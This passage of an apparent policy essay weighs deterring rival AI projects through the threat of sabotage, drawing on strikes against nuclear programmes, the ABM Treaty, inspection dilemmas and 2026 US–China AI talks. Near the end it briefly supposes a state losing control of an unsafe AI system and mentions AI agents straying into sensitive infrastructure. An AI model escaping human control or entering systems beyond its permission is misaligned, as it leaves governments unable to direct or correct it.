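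The answer affects whether the raid was worth carrying out. Suppose that the programme in the worked example would shift power by only 0.1 without an attack, so that peace is worth up to 2.0 to the laggard. An attack delays the shift, which makes the present worth 1.7 and the future 3.3, but the leader responds with a more determined programme that eventually shifts power by 0.3. Peace is then worth only 1.83, so the laggard is worse off despite the delay. If the programme would have shifted power by 0.3 even without the attack, the same delay would have raised the value of peace from 1.2 to 1.83.

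In August 1981, within weeks of the raid, State Department officials judged that it had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes their assessment.

Israel and Iraq did not go to war over the raid. Iraq was already fighting Iran, which probably left it little capacity for a second conflict.

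### Syria's secret reactor

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The IAEA later concluded that it was very likely a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Inspectors did not see the site until after Syria had cleared away the wreckage, so Israel had to rely on its own intelligence when it attacked.

Syria did not retaliate, and no evidence has emerged that it rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny that anything important had happened. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it hard to know what Syria would otherwise have done.

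In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer proposed that whether a state gives up or tries harder after an attack depends on how advanced its programme is. A state that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find suppliers. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists are more committed to continuing. She warned that attacking Iran, which could already enrich uranium, might lead it to get a bomb sooner. A state leading in AI would also have mastered the technology.

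### Sabotage and burial in Iran

The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines around the start of 2010, and outside analysts generally think the worm destroyed that many.

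Obama administration officials estimated that the sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought this was too high, because Iran had spare machines and its production of enriched uranium kept rising. No war followed, but while the worm stayed secret, Iran had no reason to treat the broken machines as a warning or to bargain over them.

Iran was also building a smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Western leaders revealed it in September 2009, shortly after Iran admitted to the IAEA that it was building a second plant. Construction began well before the worm did its main damage, so Iran was not reacting to that damage. Reiter wrote in 2005 that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. Fordow fits this pattern, in which an attack on one country's programme can lead another country to bury its own.

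### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three sites on 22 June. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, which relays a Reuters report, these attacks destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one that inspectors had never seen.

Officials disagreed from the start about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's programme. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. In a leaked preliminary assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. The director of the CIA said rebuilding would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

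Yamaguchi and Gambrell's *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (2026) reported that both Iran and the IAEA said in June 2026 that Iran was not enriching uranium. In October, Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The pause therefore appears to have lasted longer than the lowest estimates implied.

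That does not settle how much damage the strikes did. Iran may have held back because it expected its enemies to bomb anything it rebuilt, in which case the threat of further attacks has worked. Or Iran may be continuing its programme where inspectors cannot see.

The strikes made the programme much harder to monitor. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian outlet Tabnak's text of an IAEA report, describes what followed. At the end of June 2025, the agency decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. The two sides agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November.

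The main worry is Iran's stock of uranium. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* gives the IAEA's last estimate as 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, based on information from June 2025. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. Yamaguchi and Gambrell report that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from its stock. In November 2026, Grossi said he could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

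The agency also still does not know exactly where the enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Mediafax reports that inspectors had planned their first visit for the next day, when the bombing began.

In the earlier example of secret arming, a fall in the chance of detection from 75% to 25% raises the chance of war from zero to 70%. An attack that makes arming harder to detect could likewise make a later war more likely, even if it destroys everything it hits, though the example's figures don't describe Iran.

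Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that a larger war began on 28 February 2026 and that nuclear facilities came under attack again. Iran struck Amazon's data centres during this war. The earlier strikes were not the war's only cause, since Iran, Israel and the United States were in conflict over much else. But given this case, a government could not assume that attacks on a nuclear programme will stay limited.

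An interim agreement in June 2026 called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen." By 19 November, inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Fighting had not fully stopped either. *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) describes an American strike on an Iranian missile site that week and Iranian drone attacks on Bahrain.

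Iran says inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the IAEA probably asked to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran's objection to the threats may be a pretext, but it reflects the assurance dilemma that Pauly describes, because threats meant to make Iran comply are now its stated reason for keeping inspectors out. The United States is offering $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that its own intelligence is incomplete.

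### Why the United States did not attack China

In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. China was much larger than Iraq or Syria and still formally allied with the Soviet Union, so this case is closer to a contest between great powers.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace the US debate over attacking China's nuclear programme. An official recalled President Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs proposed looking into a nuclear attack instead.

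Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, reviewed the options in April 1964. An attack would remove an immediate reason for India to build a bomb of its own, but he saw several objections:

- American intelligence might not have found all the targets.
- The attack would gain perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with stronger air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
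- Much of the world would condemn an unprovoked attack.

The worry about intelligence was justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but the one it tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium. In December, after a spy plane took infrared images of the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, the United States finally confirmed that the plant was operating. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou alone would have left China's uranium enrichment intact.

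Johnson had also questioned whether the threat was serious enough to justify an attack. In a 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power, because the United States would remain far stronger and China would stay cautious. In the bargaining model's terms, he expected the power shift to be well below the war threshold. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China.

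President Johnson did not want a confrontation with China, especially before the 1964 election, and the Soviet Union had turned down American proposals for joint action. After the test, his administration kept watching the programme and relied on trade controls to slow it. Burr and Richelson conclude that predictions of Chinese caution were far more accurate than Kennedy's fears.

The Soviet Union made a threat of its own in August 1969, during border fighting with China, which by then had nuclear weapons. No attack followed, and Burr and Richelson say it is unclear whether Moscow meant the threat.

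### Counting the cases

The number of attacks depends on the definition. The Belfer Center brief finds only three "discriminate" attacks, those aimed specifically at nuclear facilities: Osirak, al-Kibar, and the Allied operations of 1942–43 against a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. It leaves out the bombing of nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons.

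In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack when they thought the target might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states from attacking.

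This seems to conflict with the China case, since Johnson's review mentioned both. But Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that states will accept substantial costs to stop a programme that seriously threatens them, and Johnson did not think the Chinese bomb was that dangerous. Most of the targets in such a list were also too weak to hit back hard. Officials do notice when a target can. Reiter quotes an American general, Gary Luck, as saying of the North Koreans that after an Osirak-style raid "they will be coming south."

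In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the same two political scientists, Kreps and Fuhrmann, turned from the causes of attacks to their effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. In a newspaper article, *Attacking Iran won't stop nukes*, they concluded that attacks are far less likely to delay a nuclear programme than their advocates acknowledge. Nobody can estimate the usual delay precisely, because there have been so few attacks and many of them took place during wars.

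### From reactors to data centres

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their programmes came under attack. A laggard sabotaging an American or Chinese AI programme would face a much more dangerous opponent. The restraint of the 1960s is therefore a better guide than Osirak to missile strikes on data centres. It is a weaker guide to cyberattacks, because Stuxnet shows that states will use covert sabotage when they hesitate to bomb.

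The record also leaves out threats that worked. Fuhrmann and Kreps could count attacks that governments considered, but not weapons programmes that governments never began because they expected an attack. Since a state usually attacks only after its threats have failed, a history made up mostly of attacks makes threats look less effective than they are.

Nuclear programmes have narrower bottlenecks than AI development. Iraq had one suitable reactor and depended on France for the fuel, so losing the reactor forced it to start again with a different technology. A large AI company has several data centres and can rent others. It also earns money from the same chips it uses for research, so it would have commercial reasons to rebuild even if its government lost interest in the race.

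A leader in AI might have less room than Iraq did to respond to an attack by expanding its programme. Saddam's programme was small before the raid and could grow many times over. An AI industry already spending as much as it can on chips and power could not grow as much, although a government might take over the companies, combine their computing power and stop them publishing their research.

The value of a delay depends most on the speed of development. A delay of four or five years did not seem enough to justify attacking China in 1964, but a much shorter one could decide an AI race if the two sides were only months apart. The leader would also need to stay hidden for much less time than Iraq, which worked in secret for ten years without finishing a bomb. If an intelligence recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, a laggard that lost sight of the programme after an attack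 might not find it again before the work was done.

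## Could both sides agree to stay vulnerable?

A leader can undo the threat of sabotage by hiding or hardening its AI programme, so the balance lasts only if something limits both hiding and hardening. The two states might agree on limits, but the agreement would have to hold even if the leader was tempted to harden its facilities once the laggard had settled.

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's nuclear missiles. The agreement lasted 30 years.

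### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against long-range missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. Each country could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each site. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, while the United States built a site in North Dakota and closed it in 1976.

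A state that could shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to make up for the defences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes arms control in this period as an effort to remove or limit whatever made deterrence unstable.

The two sides watched each other by satellite rather than letting inspectors in. They agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were looking for, and they took their doubts to a joint commission. In 1983, the United States spotted that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the border areas where the treaty allowed new early-warning radars. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and later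 dismantled the radar. The treaty survived, partly because a single unfinished radar could not protect the Soviet Union from attack.

Either state could leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, saying that the United States needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with small arsenals. President Putin called this a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

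An agreement about AI could withstand much less cheating than one about missile defence. Mueller writes in the Perry World House volume that the superpowers stayed vulnerable mainly because physics makes missile defence difficult, not because the United States wanted to be vulnerable. If one side launched 1,000 warheads and each of 100 interceptors hit its target, 900 warheads would still get through. In the worked example, by contrast, hardening that reduces the effect of sabotage from 60% to 40% turns peace into war.

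The superpowers also gave up roughly the same thing, whereas an AI leader would have more to lose than the laggard. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. A race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. Notice periods would also matter more. Six months' notice was short compared with the time needed to build a missile defence, but an intelligence recursion might finish within that period.

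### An earlier red line

MIRI's Technical Governance Team accepts that states will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, but it thinks MAIM would have to change a good deal to deter states from trying to build it.

The most important change is to the red line, because a line at fully automated AI research leaves little time between permitted work, such as AI that writes software, and a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Drawing the line at some lesser ability would not help much, because a model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training.

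MIRI also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections. Without inspections, a state can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line, so it can't convincingly threaten to respond if the rival does. It would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, and the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

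MIRI proposes drawing the line at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily than research, and they have longer to do it. At the 10% monthly chance of discovery used earlier, a laggard has an 85% chance of finding a data centre that takes 18 months to build, compared with 27% for a three-month recursion. Only the first exceeds the 75% needed to deter the leader.

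This would change the purpose of the threat to preventing advanced AI development altogether, which MIRI accepts would delay some of AI's benefits. The leader would therefore give up more by complying and have more reason to race. MIRI suggests studying whether states could combine threats with inducements, including credible assurances that they will share the benefits. Such assurances would help, but the bargaining problem arose because the leader could not give them.

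### A limit on hardening

An earlier red line limits how much computing power the leader can gather, but not how well it can protect what it has. The ABM Treaty, which allowed each side a small defence, could be a model for limiting protection. States could agree that each may keep some computing power in hardened sites for military and intelligence work, but must leave the rest exposed.

Suppose the power shift is proportional to the capacity that survives an attack, and sabotage can destroy 80% of exposed capacity but no hardened capacity. If sabotage is costless, the laggard in the example keeps the peace as long as sabotage can remove at least half of the 0.3 shift, so the leader can harden up to 37.5% of its capacity. If sabotage costs the laggard 0.1, the leader can harden only up to 27%.

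Satellites could help check a limit on fortifying data centres, but not a limit on their computer security. The states would therefore find it easier to keep data centres vulnerable to missiles than to cyberattacks, although cyberattacks are less likely to start a war.

Delaney advises supporters of MAIM to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, which would ease this problem. Supporters of an American race would instead have to invest in hardening and distributed training before anyone attacks. A government has to choose early, because its companies may build the data centres while it waits to see which policy works.

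Delaney also identifies measures that both groups could support, including research on verification. He thinks whether MAIM could last for years will depend largely on verification. Without it, each state would be under pressure to start a secret project before its rival did.

### The price of weak security

A company that leaves itself vulnerable to a rival government is also vulnerable to criminals, terrorists and other states. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Nonproliferation is one of the three parts of its strategy, alongside deterrence and competitiveness, as Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The proposal therefore needs AI projects that a rival state can disrupt but that no dangerous actor can steal from.

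The think tank IFP recommends that US government agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and test the guidelines in a government facility. Effective guidelines would probably also make it harder for a foreign government to get into the systems it hoped to sabotage.

Suppose weak security lets the laggard remove 60% of the power shift through sabotage, but also gives each of five other groups an independent 10% chance of stealing the leader's best model. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Better security might reduce each group's chance to 1% and the overall chance to 5%. But if it also means sabotage can remove only 40% of the power shift, the laggard in the example goes to war.

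Weak security may not keep the peace either. When sabotage can remove 60% of the shift, peace is worth 1.92 to the laggard and war is worth 1.8. If a theft by one of the other groups would lower the laggard's payoff by more than about 0.3, perhaps because the thieves would use the model to build a biological weapon, the 41% risk of such a theft outweighs the advantage of peace. This assumes that a war would leave nothing to steal.

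Theft by the laggard itself is different, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Delaney suggests that if China could keep stealing American models well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never gain a large lead, in which case China would have no need to attack. But he adds that China may have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

The leader could try to stay vulnerable to sabotage without exposing itself to theft, by guarding its model weights closely while leaving its buildings, power supply and cooling exposed. But this would push the laggard towards physical attacks, which are riskier than cyberattacks.

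The United States left the ABM Treaty after three decades because it feared attack by third parties, even though only a few states had long-range missiles. Far more groups can attempt a cyberattack. A government that had promised to keep its AI companies' security weak would have to defend that promise after every theft.

### What inspectors would learn

The states would also need a way to check that neither was hiding a project. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access a state needs to be sure its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley applies this argument to AI. If inspections good enough to prove compliance would also help guide an attack, there may be no agreement that both sides can accept.

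Disagreement over inspections helped to defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests. Inspections were needed because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

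The worked example gives a rough estimate of what inspections are worth to the leader. When detection is poor, an honest leader has to concede so much to reassure the laggard that it keeps only 2.8, the same as it would get from war. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 75%, the leader can keep up to 3.2, a gain of at most 0.4. Suppose the laggard could use what its inspectors learn to do 2.0 of extra damage in a later crisis. The leader should then refuse inspections if it thinks the chance of that damage is above 20%.

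For a data centre, the cost of inspection depends on what the inspectors check:

| What inspectors check | What this could prove | What else it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | The state has no large undeclared stock | A list of targets |
| Size and timing of training runs | No large run has gone undeclared | How fast the state is advancing, and when an attack would do most harm |
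| Code and data | Whether AI systems are automating AI research | Methods to copy and flaws to exploit |

MAIM makes the trade-off less severe in one respect, because a leader that has agreed to stay vulnerable has already accepted that the laggard knows where to strike. Sharing a list of targets therefore concedes less. But the leader would also have to trust the laggard not to strike while the leader complied, which is the assurance dilemma again. Inspecting code and data would expose much more than the leader had agreed to.

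In the Perry World House volume, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look almost identical, and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it, so inspectors who tried to tell the uses apart would learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear power is easier to inspect because it is a small, separate part of the economy, and a visit to a power plant reveals little about a state's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA that would inspect the most general AI models.

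Their argument is strongest against inspecting code and data. An agreement limiting the number of chips in one place doesn't require inspectors to know whether the chips serve an army or a shopping website. Treating both the same way avoids part of the dead zone, but it also restricts harmless uses.

Fujimoto and Benz's work allows a similar distinction between what inspectors can measure and what they can't. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Nobody has a comparable test for what harm an AI model might do, but inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

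### Accounting for computing power

Daley describes a possible agreement based on computing power. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips covered by the agreement. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly run office would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with lists of chips. If the two did not match, the office could ask for limited access to a site. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how their owners had used them without revealing the details of the training.

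This agreement would warn each state of what the other was doing but would not limit how far either could go. Daley thinks it would be most acceptable if neither side expected a small lead to become permanent. If a large lead could bring lasting dominance, the trailing state would welcome the warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. The agreement is therefore least likely in the situation MAIM is meant for, unless the threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to sign.

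Better technology might not be enough. AI that helps inspectors find cheating in the records also helps them deduce secrets from the same records. A government may respond by releasing less, which leaves the other side with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement there can then cite that doubt to demand more access. Daley's main claim is that solving one of these problems can make another worse.

Records of training runs would also leave out improvements that developers make after training, and a recursion might use most of its computing power to run AI researchers rather than to train a new model. An agreement aimed at recursions would have to cover these uses too. No record of computation would show how well a data centre could withstand an attack, so the states would need separate checks on hardening.

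Vaynman and Volpe prefer an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably separate from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. They point out that the superpowers once launched missiles and space rockets from similar sites. By the 1970s, the superpowers had moved the missiles into hardened silos and left the rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. A cartel could make some weapons easier to limit. It would do less for MAIM, because the project a laggard fears could be a commercial one until it succeeded.

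### Restraint as an alternative

Patell and Guest propose that the United States try to convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. Under this strategy of restraint, the United States could protect its data centres as well as it liked, because its rivals' safety would depend on how it used its AI rather than on their ability to destroy that AI.

The proposal has two main parts. Costly signals, such as the public pledges discussed earlier, either reveal what the United States intends or give it more to lose by breaking its word. "Foreclosure guarantees" would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy another state, even if it later wanted to. The options Patell and Guest list include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models behave and changing the rules on war powers. They also consider more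 speculative mechanisms that depend on future technology.

Delaney describes a strong version in which American models would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build replacement models without this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to check that the models in use had the safeguard, which would require the most intrusive kind of inspection.

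The rival's uncertainty can make partial reassurance enough. Patell and Guest also mention that the rival may expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint needs to last only until it does. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

More restraint can also make up for less vulnerability, and vice versa. Suppose a restrained leader bargains as if power had not shifted, and the laggard receives everything currently at stake and can sabotage without harming itself.

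| Part of the 0.3 shift that sabotage can remove | Lowest chance of restraint at which the laggard keeps the peace |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | None needed |
| 40% | 17% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 0% | 50% |

A leader that reduces its facilities' vulnerability to sabotage from 60% to 40% could avoid war by persuading the laggard that the leader has a one-in-six chance of behaving well. Partial restraint and partial vulnerability seem much more achievable than full restraint or full vulnerability.

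### Resilience as an alternative

RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, combines a more resilient American AI industry with ways to counter new military capabilities that a rival gains from AI. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Resilience is safest when both states have it and most dangerous when only the leader does, because its two halves affect bargaining differently. Protecting the leader's AI industry removes the laggard's option of sabotage, as supporters of MAIM fear. But if the laggard adopted the other half and learned to counter the leader's new weapons, the power shift would shrink. In the example, countermeasures that reduced the shift from 0.3 to 0.15 would prevent war without any sabotage.

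Mazarr's separate proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is more explicit about protection. He recommends concealing, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry, and argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. In his view, peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to attack first. Protecting that ability is stabilising. But while a missile submarine only lets its owner punish an attacker, a protected AI programme might also let its owner disarm a rival.

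Rideout, or hardening against sabotage, has a practical advantage over restraint and agreed vulnerability because a state can start on its own and does not need its rival to believe a promise. If nuclear weapons still guarantee the laggard a large enough share, as Fearon expects, hardening is unlikely to lead to war and looks like the better policy. If the laggard fears losing that guarantee, one-sided hardening is the most dangerous of the three options, and the leader would need to combine it with restraint.

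Neither alternative addresses the danger of a state losing control of its AI. A restrained leading state with well-protected data centres could still build an unsafe system, and its rival would find it harder to intervene. People who consider this the greatest danger have more reason to favour MIRI's early red line, despite its drawbacks.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about any of these arrangements. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries also agreed to create a channel for AI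 incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected exchanges on testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was operating. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* said it was unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer a call.

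Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account also mentioned a planned "action plan" for strategic stability. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

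None of these announced measures limits sabotage or provides for verification. The incident channel is the most relevant. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents accidentally getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. A government could use the channel to explain that the intrusion was not an attack. But the channel would be less useful after a suspicious failure in a training run, because a state that had sabotaged the run would deny it just as an innocent one would.

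A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions also does not restrict the AI race, because a state could keep that promise while automating all its AI research. Neither government has said how the other would check compliance.

The United States is still acting alone on computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Washington may learn more about who uses these chips by enforcing the controls, but this will not give Beijing similar information about American projects.

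Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by The Straits Times, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi should have another chance to talk at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
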